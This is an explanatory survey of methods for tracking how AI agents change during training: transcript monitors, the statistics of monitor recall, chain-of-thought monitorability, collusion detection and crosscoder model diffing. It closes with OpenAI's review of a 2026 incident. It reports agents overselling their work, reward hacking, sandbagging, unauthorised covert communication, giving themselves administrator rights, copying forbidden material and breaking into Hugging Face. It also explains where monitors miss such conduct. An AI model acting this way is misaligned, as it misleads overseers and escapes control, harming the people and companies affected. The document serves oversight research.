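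More games would help, since Duffy and colleagues note that results in Diplomacy vary widely between matches. But even a clear improvement would not confirm the hypotheses, because the added text also contained 30 examples. Many included specific moves and negotiating positions that might help an inexperienced player regardless of the headings they appeared under. One example under "Calculated Risk-Taking" describes a plan to "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict". A fairer control would add the same amount of text from the trained agent's games, without the hypotheses.

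An overall gain also does not show which hypotheses contributed. According to the paper, all ten came from Meta-Features, but the ones about targeting Germany and taking risks closely match hypotheses from the summaries. Three of the ten (on explicit exchanges, formal non-aggression pacts and risk-taking) had lowered accuracy in the study with people.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the behaviours together instead of one at a time and left causal relationships largely untested. They also note that their analysis covers a single environment and few training runs, and that they did not try using the features to monitor a run in progress and intervene. They suggest larger intervention experiments, tests in other environments, and sparse autoencoders that can take in more context.

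## Searching transcripts with language-model monitors

Yan and colleagues used features and staged summaries to find behaviours worth naming. Once a behaviour has a name, a language model can check every transcript for it, and a developer can plot how often it occurs at each checkpoint. Other tools compare groups of transcripts to find behaviours that nobody has named yet.

### Counting a behaviour that someone has described

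The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used language models to search its evaluation transcripts for cheating because its staff could not read them all.

Two widely used tools are Docent, which Transluce built, and Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* calls each automated check a scanner. The simplest scanners answer a yes-or-no question about each transcript, such as whether a misconfigured environment stopped the agent from finishing its task.

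*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which single agents scored unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges. In some transcripts, the agent declined to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The researchers therefore wrote a language-model scanner with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal. The scanner reads whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The paper also recommends requiring a scanner to cite the relevant passage and to explain its reasoning before it gives a grade, since scanners sometimes report content that isn't there.

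Docent follows a similar procedure. In Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a language model judges each transcript separately against a written description of the behaviour, and a second step groups the results, for example by cause. Transluce's *Rubrics and Judges* no longer recommends writing these descriptions by hand, because the software now generates the steps. Someone still has to check that the generated wording describes the behaviour they want to find.

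Good descriptions of a behaviour usually come from reading transcripts. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers first reviewed individual sessions and chose two behaviours to count. One was "overselling", in which an agent suggests that its work is more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. They then built and validated a language-model judge to measure how often overselling happened.

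A chain-of-thought monitor applies the same approach to an agent's written reasoning, which helps more with some behaviours than others. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) found that access to the reasoning was important for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but not for detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. METR also expects that some sandbagging leaves no evidence in the transcript.

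### Comparing groups with Hodoscope

A monitor can miss a behaviour that its instructions don't describe. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action by a coding agent that had looked through a project's version history and found the official solution to its task. Claude called the action "a routine investigation step", but recognised the problem after reading a description of the exploit.

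Hodoscope is a tool for finding actions that are more common in one group of transcripts than in others. A person then decides whether those actions matter. The tool first splits each transcript into actions, usually single tool calls. A language model summarises what the agent did in each action and why, leaving out details such as file names, so two agents that search different codebases for a function get nearly identical summaries.

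An embedding model converts each summary into 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Another algorithm, t-SNE, places the summaries on a two-dimensional map and tries to keep similar ones close together. Hodoscope then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. With *K* groups, the density difference for group *g* at point *p* is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] Σ_{h≠g} f_h(p),

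where f_g(p) is the group's own density and the sum covers the other groups. If three groups have densities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.03 at some point, the difference for the first group is 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07. The map shows such areas in red, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order. It starts where the density difference is largest, then favours actions that are both distinctive and far from those already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't read many near-identical actions.

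Zhong and colleagues used language-model monitors to search transcripts of single agents on three coding benchmarks. On Commit0, where agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software library, they found a flaw that neither they nor the benchmark's maintainers had known about. The version history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so a 12.5-point drop may be only two tasks, and some of these drops could be due to chance.

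In the other two tests, Hodoscope found problems that were already known. ImpossibleBench sets tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and Hodoscope revealed several kinds of cheating, including editing a task's tests. On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, Hodoscope identified a model called iQuest that had used the version history. In each case, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and read at most 12 actions.

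They also measured how far down the suggested order a reviewer would have to read to reach the first clear case of misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Benchmark | Share of actions that were clear misbehaviour | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

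Hodoscope reduced the effort by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random reading. But its central idea, comparing groups, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, starting with the most common kinds of action in the misbehaving group was nearly as effective.

The figures also depend on the reviewer already looking at the right group. Commit0 had 15 models, and someone who started with another model's list would have had more to read. The figures rely on a simple rule to identify misbehaviour, but a person might read the crucial action without recognising it.

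Hodoscope needs a comparison group, and it loses much of its advantage when a behaviour is equally common in every group. A behaviour that occurs in only one transcript may not form a visible cluster. Many of the differences Hodoscope finds are harmless, such as a preference for a different debugging method.

A developer could study a training run by using early and late checkpoints as the groups, though Zhong and colleagues did not test this. Since Hodoscope treats each action separately, a promise and the attack that breaks it would be two unrelated points on the map. The summaries would also need to include the names of the powers in Diplomacy, or they would hide agents turning against Germany.

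### Turning flags into a rate

Once a reviewer has found a behaviour, a monitor can count it across the run. Its *recall* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of other transcripts it flags by mistake.

Suppose a checkpoint produces 10,000 trajectories, of which 0.1% contain the behaviour, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 9 of the 10 real cases and about 100 of the other 9,990 trajectories, so only 9 of about 109 flags are correct. A plot of the flag rate would show 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

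The plot would also be poor at showing changes in how common the behaviour is. If the behaviour became twice as common, the monitor would flag 18 real cases and the same 100 or so false ones. The total would rise from 109 to 118, but two such totals typically differ by about 15 through chance alone.

In principle, a correction can remove the false positives. If *q* is the share of trajectories flagged, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the true rate is

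p = (q − f) / (r − f).

Here that gives (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.1%. But a small error in *f* changes the estimate a lot. Assuming a false-positive rate of 0.9% would give an estimate of 0.21%, and assuming 1.1% would give a negative one. Measuring *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 transcripts known not to contain the behaviour.

For rare behaviour, it's easier to have people read all 109 flagged transcripts. They confirm 9 cases, and dividing by the monitor's recall gives 9/0.9 = 10, or 0.1% of all transcripts. This estimate doesn't depend on the false-positive rate, but it is imprecise because 9 cases are few. A 95% interval for the expected number of confirmed cases runs from about 4 to 17.

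Recall is harder to check because the missed cases are among the transcripts nobody has read. Dubois and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of unflagged transcripts as well as flagged ones. In the example, the 9,891 unflagged transcripts include one missed case. A reviewer who read 300 of them would almost certainly find nothing, but that result would be compatible with up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts being missed cases, or about 99. Recall could then be as low as 8%.

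A more efficient method is to run a broader scanner first and review what it flags. For example, Dubois and colleagues describe flagging all internet use to find cheating by internet search. They also suggest synthetic examples for rare categories, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. METR describes its own prompted examples as often obvious, and Xun and colleagues found that prompted behaviour differed considerably from natural examples.

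### When recall changes during training

Developers can keep a monitor's model and instructions the same for every checkpoint. Changing either can change the monitor's recall, so Dubois and colleagues call for validating a monitor again whenever its model changes. When Zhong and colleagues added examples of cheating to a monitor's instructions, two weaker monitoring models did better but the strongest did worse.

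A fixed monitor's recall can change during training because the transcripts change. The agent may reason more briefly, use different words or stop mentioning what influenced it. The table below uses hypothetical numbers to show the effect of a fall in recall from 75% to 25%, assuming that people check every flag and remove the false ones.

| | Real cases | Recall | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
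| Early checkpoint | 120 | 75% | 90 |
| Late checkpoint, behaviour unchanged | 120 | 25% | 30 |
| Late checkpoint, behaviour three times as common | 360 | 25% | 90 |

In the second row, the behaviour seems to have become much rarer, although its frequency hasn't changed. In the third, its frequency has tripled but the count is flat. A rise in recall would have the opposite effect and could make a steady behaviour look new.

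False positives can also become more common as transcripts get longer. Suppose a monitor reads each transcript in sections and wrongly flags one section in 1,000. It will wrongly flag about 1.0% of transcripts with 10 sections and 1.9% of transcripts with 19. If transcripts became 90% longer during training, the number of false flags would almost double.

The recall figures in the table come from *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026), which tested single-agent checkpoints that another team had trained with reinforcement learning on reward-hacking objectives. In each test, the model wrote a program and chose which software library to use. The prompt included a passing remark against the library it would normally pick, such as a concern about how the project treated its contributors. When the model switched libraries,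 a monitor read its reasoning to judge whether the remark had influenced the switch.

For OLMo, a model with seven billion parameters, the monitor detected the influence in 75% of switches before this training, 42% at step 100, 50% at step 480 and 25% at step 1,200. For the much larger GPT-OSS 120B, detection stayed between 88% and 94% at all four checkpoints.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland call the OLMo trend "suggestive rather than conclusive" because each checkpoint had few cases. If each of the test's eight tasks ran once with each of its 11 remarks, the final checkpoint's 22% switch rate would mean at most about 19 switches, and the 95% margin on its detection rate would be about 20 points either way. OLMo also switched less often as training went on, from 41% of runs to 22%, so the later figures may cover a different mix of tasks. The test monitored for biased library choices, and recall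 for reward hacking could have changed differently.

Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied two small single-agent models during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. They planted hints in test questions and asked a monitor whether the written reasoning revealed the hints' influence. Their score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged.

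The table shows gains averaged over both models. The first column gives the largest gain in the first 300 steps, and the second gives any gain over that peak by step 800.

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Picking the best of several noisy checkpoints favours positive results, so the smaller early gains may be partly due to chance. But the training data clearly mattered, since one model trained on science became harder to monitor on some tests. Better task performance did not reliably come with more revealing reasoning, so a rising reward curve can't replace measuring the monitor's recall.

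The two studies used different models, rewards and tests, so their results don't contradict each other. Both give developers a reason to measure recall at several checkpoints. With 50 known cases per checkpoint, a measured recall of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so developers could detect a fall to 25% but not a fall to 65%.

Tests with planted hints raise another difficulty, because the model might have given the same answer without the hint. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, calculate what such tests can establish. Suppose the model gives a certain answer in 40 of 100 runs with a hint and 10 of 100 without it. At least 30 of the 40 answers must then be due to the hint. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 24 of the 40, all 24 could be among those 30, for a recall of 80%. Or 10 could be among the other answers, leaving 14 of 30, or 47%.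 In general, if *d* is the share detected and R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the answer with and without the hint, the recall for answers caused by the hint lies between

(d + R − 1)/R and d/R,

with limits of 0 and 1. A rise from 60% to 70% in the measured detection rate could therefore occur without any rise in this recall.

### Reading several agents' transcripts together

A monitor that reads one transcript at a time can miss what agents do jointly. Suppose a planning agent tells a testing agent to skip a slow test, the tester skips it, and a third agent reports that every test it received has passed. Each transcript looks ordinary on its own, but together they may show that the team dropped a test that would have failed.

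Grouping the results afterwards doesn't solve this, because a case that looks innocent in every transcript never reaches the grouping step. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists multi-agent transcripts among the inputs it can handle, but the combined input may be very long. Seven Diplomacy transcripts of 50,000 tokens each total 350,000 tokens, and Dubois and colleagues warn that scanners often struggle with long inputs. One option is to merge only the messages and moves in chronological order, leaving out the agents' private reasoning.

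Another option is to score each agent and then combine the scores. Suppose one team of five has suspicion scores of 0.9, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another has five scores of 0.3. The first team ranks as more suspicious if we use the highest score, but the second does if we add the scores. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that no single rule for combining scores can be expected to work best for every kind of collusion.

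Some signals appear only when agents are compared with each other. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) scores each pair of agents by how much more their internal activations share with each other than with those of other agents. The method assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. It did barely better than chance when the agents had different roles, so it might fail on a team of voters and an aggregator.

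Honest teamwork can also look like collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) therefore includes tests of agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel and agents that are told to collude but refuse. A transcript monitor needs similar comparisons, because otherwise it may count how often agents cooperate instead of how often they collude.

Flags on transcripts from the same game are correlated. If one agent lies, the others may discuss the lie, and the monitor may flag all their transcripts. Suppose 10,000 trajectories come from about 1,430 seven-player games, and the correlation between flags within a game is 0.5. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.5 = 4, so the data give about as much information as 2,500 independent trajectories, and the margin of error doubles. Games that start from the same conditions, as in GRPO, may be correlated too. Evaluators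 can account for these correlations by resampling whole games, or whole groups of games, when they calculate the margin of error.

False alarms also add up across a team. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of transcripts and its errors are independent, about 7% of seven-player games will contain at least one false flag.

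## Comparing the internal features of checkpoints

A model can process the same situation differently at two checkpoints even when the agent's transcripts look alike. Researchers look for such changes by comparing the checkpoints' internal activations, a technique called model diffing. Yan and colleagues' method could not make this comparison because it labelled the agent's text with features from a different model.

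### Why separately found features don't match

One way to compare checkpoints is to train a sparse autoencoder on each and look for features that appear only in the later checkpoint's autoencoder. A feature found this way may not reflect a change in the model, because two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of autoencoders on one model and one set of texts, changing only the random seed.

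Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one autoencoder may not correspond to feature 12 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore paired the features using an algorithm that maximizes their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one). In Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder was larger. A developer who compared two identical copies of Llama this way might wrongly conclude that 70% of the features were new.

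Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they aren't just noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features that fail to recur add little to the reconstruction, but lie in regions of activation space that do recur. An unmatched feature may therefore reflect a different way of dividing the same space, and is not by itself evidence that the model represents something new.

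### One set of features, several decoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single set of features for all the checkpoints at once. Each checkpoint *c* reads the same text, which gives an activation vector **x**_c for every token. The encoder combines these vectors into one list of feature activations:

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which reconstructs that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

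x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

Training minimises

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_i,c‖,

where d_i,c is the decoder vector for feature *i* in checkpoint *c*. The two terms do the same jobs as in a sparse autoencoder's loss, but the penalty on an active feature now also grows with the size of its decoder vectors.

Suppose a feature's decoder vector has a size of 0.1 for the early checkpoint and 2.0 for the late one. When the feature's activation is 3, it adds a vector of size 0.3 to the early reconstruction and one of size 6 to the late reconstruction. The relative decoder norm expresses the difference as one number:

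‖d_late‖ / (‖d_early‖ + ‖d_late‖) = 2.0 / 2.1 ≈ 0.95.

A value near 1 means the feature belongs mainly to the late checkpoint, a value near 0 means it belongs mainly to the early one, and 0.5 means both represent it equally strongly. The value doesn't measure how often an agent writes about the feature's concept, because both checkpoints read the same text. If training made ultimatums more common but left the model's representation of an ultimatum unchanged, the value would still be 0.5.

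### Following features through pretraining

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to compare pretraining checkpoints of three open models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints around jumps in accuracy or shifts in the activations. The Pythia checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. The OLMo checkpoints ranged from 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens, and those of the multilingual model BLOOM from 550 million to 341 billion. Most of the crosscoders covered three checkpoints at a time.

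The test task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural noun. A large decoder vector doesn't prove that a feature matters for this task, so Bayazit and colleagues also estimated each feature's *indirect effect*. They started from

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

and asked how much *m* would rise if the feature were set to zero. If the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1, *m* is −2.08. If removing the feature changes these to 0.6 and 0.3, *m* becomes −0.69, and the indirect effect is 1.39. The *relative* indirect effect is one checkpoint's share of the total. If the same feature had an effect of 0.20 at an earlier checkpoint, the later one's share would be 1.39/1.59, or 87%.

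The table gives these shares for some of Pythia's features.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

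The model relied first on particular words and fragments, then on broader grammatical classes. Accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but new features kept appearing. In BLOOM, many early features responded to a single language. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both points.

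The shares are approximate because Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing every feature. They also interpreted the features by hand. The formula ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets a 50% share at each and looks stable.

### Why reinforcement learning generalises

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) applied crosscoders to single-agent reinforcement learning. They trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, and the other with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model. They trained the crosscoders on 400 million tokens, half from reasoning traces and half from general text.

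Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved some other skills. The smaller model's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose from 20.1% to 50.5%, while the fine-tuned version scored 19.6%. Most features had a relative decoder norm near 0.5 after either kind of training, but fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8 and reinforcement learning produced few.

Shi and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of training, because the starting model and the problems were the same. But the learning rate was 50 times higher for fine-tuning, so larger updates could explain some of the difference.

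They also saved five checkpoints from each run, trained a separate crosscoder to compare each one with the base model, and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. The lists for fine-tuning overlapped heavily from one checkpoint to the next, but those for reinforcement learning barely overlapped until late in training. Shi and colleagues interpret this low overlap as continual turnover of features. The evidence is weak because, as they point out, features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable. Also, when few features are strongly specific to the trained model, small random differences determine which ones make the top 50. A single crosscoder covering all five checkpoints would be a better test. They did train a joint crosscoder on the base model and the two final models, and it confirmed that reinforcement learning produced fewer model-specific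 features.

To find features behind the wider improvement, Shi and colleagues took questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. They looked for features that were more active in the trained model on all five non-mathematical tests, and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting these features to zero made the smaller trained model fail 46.2% of the selected questions from OpenBookQA, a science test. Raising their activity in the base models corrected 36.3% of the questions for the smaller model and 12.5% for the larger. The effects also appeared on two tests that the researchers had not used to choose the features.

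However, the way Shi and colleagues selected the questions guarantees the direction of these results. The trained model starts with every answer right and can only get worse, while the base model starts with every answer wrong and can only improve. OpenBookQA has four options, so an intervention that made the base model guess at random would correct about 25% of the questions, which is more than the larger model's gain. They report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect would come from disturbing any features. Scoring all the questions, including those the base model already got right, would also show whether the intervention corrects more answers than it spoils.

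### One feature for tool use

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. They trained 48 crosscoders on 40,000 samples of web text and 40,000 examples of tool use. Thirty-six of these were dedicated-feature crosscoders, which reserve some features for each model and share the rest.

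They then steered the trained model by amplifying chosen features while it ran. Amplifying one of its reserved features raised tool correctness by 65.0 percentage points (95% interval 47.9 to 82.1). The table compares this with other choices, each at its best steering strength.

| Features amplified | How many | Gain in tool correctness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the trained model | 1 | 65.0 |
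| Shared by both models | 1 | 32.5 |
| Shared by both models | 38 | 62.5 |
| From an ordinary crosscoder | 1 | 47.5 |
| From an ordinary crosscoder | 33 | 70.0 |

The reserved feature was the most efficient, but there were other ways to get a large gain. Each figure comes from 40 prompts, so the intervals for the two single-feature gains of 65.0 and 47.5 points overlap. The 65-point gain is also the best result from a search over numbers of features and steering strengths, and Shportko and colleagues haven't repeated it on new prompts. At seven of the nine layers they examined, a single feature still gave a gain of at least 35 points.

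Amplifying features reserved for the base model had no effect because the design prevents those features from reaching the trained model. The result only confirms that the software worked and isn't evidence about tool use. Amplifying a random direction by the same amount would be a more useful control.

"Tool correctness" means that the model names one of the tools listed in the prompt, whether or not the call is useful. In the published example, the unsteered model asked the user what they wanted. The steered model made up a request to split a list of numbers and then called the right tool for it, which counts as an improvement on this measure. So Shportko and colleagues describe the intervention as changing the model's propensity to make tool calls, and don't claim that the base model lacked the ability.

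The crosscoders also changed the behaviour of the models they were meant to describe. Replacing the trained model's activations with their reconstructions raised its tool correctness from 19% to 50.1% on average, before any steering, though an accurate reconstruction should leave behaviour about the same. The base model's score rose from zero to 6.8%, apparently because the shared features carried some of the tool-calling signal into it.

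### When a shared feature looks new

The way a crosscoder is trained can make a feature falsely appear to belong to only one checkpoint. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces two such errors to the penalty on decoder size.

One error, *complete shrinkage*, affects concepts that a checkpoint represents only weakly. Consider a feature whose activation is always 1, and whose decoder vector should have a size of *s*. The crosscoder picks the size *w* that minimises

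(s − w)² + λw,

which is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 0.8 in the late checkpoint gets a decoder of size 0.6, while the same concept at strength 0.2 in the early checkpoint gets a decoder of size zero. The relative decoder norm should be 0.8, but it comes out as 1, so a concept that training strengthened looks like one that training created.

The other error, *latent decoupling*, occurs when the crosscoder splits one concept into separate features for the two checkpoints. One shared feature with two decoder vectors incurs the same penalty as two features with one vector each, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, each supposedly exclusive to one model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

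Their test for both errors, Latent Scaling, takes a feature that looks exclusive to the late model and, for each model separately, finds the multiplier β that makes the feature best fit that model's activations. The ratio β_early/β_late is near 0 if the feature is truly exclusive to the late model and near 1 if both models contain it equally. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features looked exclusive to the chat model, but these errors affected most of them.

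The errors largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text. *Crosscoding Through Time* and the study by Shi and colleagues both used the penalty, which may have exaggerated the number of features specific to fine-tuning. However, the penalty can't easily explain why reinforcement learning produced so few of them.

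Even without these errors, a change in activation scale can shift the results. If training made all of a model's activations 20% larger, the relative norm of every shared feature would rise from 0.5 to 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55.

### Finding small changes

Crosscoders can also miss real changes, especially after narrow training that affects behaviour in only a few situations. If one feature reduces the reconstruction error on half of all tokens, and another reduces it by the same amount per token on one token in 10,000, the common feature reduces the average loss 5,000 times as much. A crosscoder with few active features per token will therefore tend to leave out the rare one.

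Dedicated-feature crosscoders deal with this by reserving a section of features for each model and setting those features' decoders for the other model to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested the design on artificial data in which they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model. It recovered more of these concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. A feature's place in the reserved section is not evidence that it is exclusive, because the design sets the other decoder to zero whatever the feature represents.

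Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further and train the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations. They add the term

‖(x_late − x_early) − (W_late − W_early) z‖²

to the loss, where **z** contains only the features not designated as shared. They also change the text. Both models write responses to general prompts, and then both read all the responses, which brings out differences that ordinary web text might not.

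They tried this on ten models, each with a known behaviour from narrow fine-tuning, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give harmful financial advice. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four by the study's count, although its text lists five successes for one version. For a model that had acquired a liking for cats from sequences of numbers, though, steering gave weak and inconsistent results unless the prompt asked about preferences.

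A method designed to find small differences could also report differences that don't exist. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, and every relative norm for the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506. Neighbouring checkpoints would be a harder test, because each update changes the weights slightly even when behaviour stays the same.

All these methods depend on the text given to the models. A crosscoder trained on web pages may have no feature for breaking a promise to an ally, because that situation rarely comes up in web pages. Kassem and colleagues included examples from the fine-tuning data by default, but report that leaving them out made no qualitative difference.

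### What a multi-agent comparison would need

The studies described here all concern single models. A brief literature search found no crosscoder study of language models trained in multi-agent settings, though one may exist. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing to follow how evaluation awareness (behaviour that reflects a model's recognition that it is being tested) emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be the closest that model diffing has come to tracking a long run.

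For a run like the Diplomacy one, every checkpoint would have to be given the same games, from the same player's seat and with the same earlier text. Differences in activations during the test then couldn't come from differences in the opponents' messages, though the opponents may still have caused the change during training.

The games should come from both early and late in training, because a feature that differs only on late games might reflect the early checkpoint's unfamiliarity with the opponents' new style. The passages also need to be long enough to include both a promise and the attack that breaks it.

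Following a run takes more than two checkpoints, because a feature can rise and fall between them. Suppose a feature's decoder norms are 0.1 at step 0, 1.8 at step 100 and 0.1 at step 200. A crosscoder trained on all three checkpoints would show the rise and fall, but one trained on only the first and last would give a relative norm of 0.5 or miss the feature. When agents have separate weights, each agent needs a decoder for every checkpoint, so a team with a voter adapter and an aggregator adapter, saved at three steps, would need six decoders. Repeating the analysis with several random seeds would show which features are stable enough to interpret.

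The compute required grows quickly. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing two checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model takes about 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and comparing three takes 12. They expect difficulties with many checkpoints of models above seven billion parameters, and Yan and colleagues' model has 235 billion. Storage is also a problem unless the software recomputes activations as it needs them. If each activation vector has 4,096 two-byte numbers, 400 million tokens take up about 3.3 terabytes per checkpoint for a single layer.

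Transcript analysis needs only the text, so an outside reviewer can do it, and one monitor can serve every checkpoint. A crosscoder requires the weights of each checkpoint and separate training for each set of checkpoints. Researchers still have to test whether the features it identifies affect behaviour. Using a crosscoder makes most sense for changes that transcripts may not reveal, such as sandbagging that leaves no written evidence.

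## OpenAI's review of a 2026 training run

Agents that OpenAI meant to work alone communicated without authorisation, and in July 2026 some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI charted one shift in the agents' behaviour only after this attack, in a retrospective review of reinforcement learning runs that contributed to the main model. The review is part of a technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August.

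The review is observational. OpenAI did not design the training to study how agents change, and it searched for these behaviours because of the July incident. The main model was Internal Model 1, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, the prototype is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part in the attack.

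### How separate agents began to communicate

OpenAI intended agents to be isolated from each other in most of its training. For "some fraction of samples", it enabled multi-agent features, which let an agent start a few subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange messages through an official tool. OpenAI doesn't say how large that fraction was.

In rare cases, agents without this tool also found ways to communicate. One agent would leave a note or file in shared infrastructure, often as its own memory. Another would find it, infer that other agents were present, and use the same place to ask for help. OpenAI gives an invented example, which it considers highly representative, of a message in which an agent posts the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another.

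Faulty tasks gave agents a reason to ask for help. On May 12, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking others to upload it. This is the first such message OpenAI has identified.

Because this happened during training, if a note brought an agent the missing file and a higher score, the next update could make leaving notes more likely. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, suspects that this is key to understanding what went wrong. OpenAI says that training did reinforce the communication, but gives no figures for how often communicating led to higher rewards.

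### What the monitors found

OpenAI ran language-model monitors over the reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of trajectories from past training runs and evaluations. It reports four trends in training.

| Behaviour | Trend | Training covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, such as finding answers online | Rose | Runs that contributed to the model |
| Probing systems outside the task | Rose | Some part of one run |
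| All unauthorised communication between agents | Roughly constant | One run |
| Severe unauthorised communication, such as sharing data | Rose sharply | One run |

The captions and text give the direction of each trend but no rates. OpenAI notes that the chart of severe communication has an expanded vertical scale, so its slope can't be compared directly with the flat line beside it. Suppose 1% of trajectories contained some unauthorised communication throughout the run, while the severe kind rose from 0.01% to 0.1%. The severe kind would have become ten times as common, but the increase of 0.09 percentage points would hardly show on a chart of the total, and someone who tracked only the total would have concluded that nothing was changing.

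The probing consisted mainly of searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network or system settings, and testing the limits of tools. Some of it earned rewards. One task told an agent to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, considered in its reasoning whether this was allowed, then copied the library and scored highly.

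### Possible origins of the communication

OpenAI believes the communication began as generalisation from multi-agent training. In its view, the model learned that collaborating helps when the official tool is available, then tried to collaborate without the tool.

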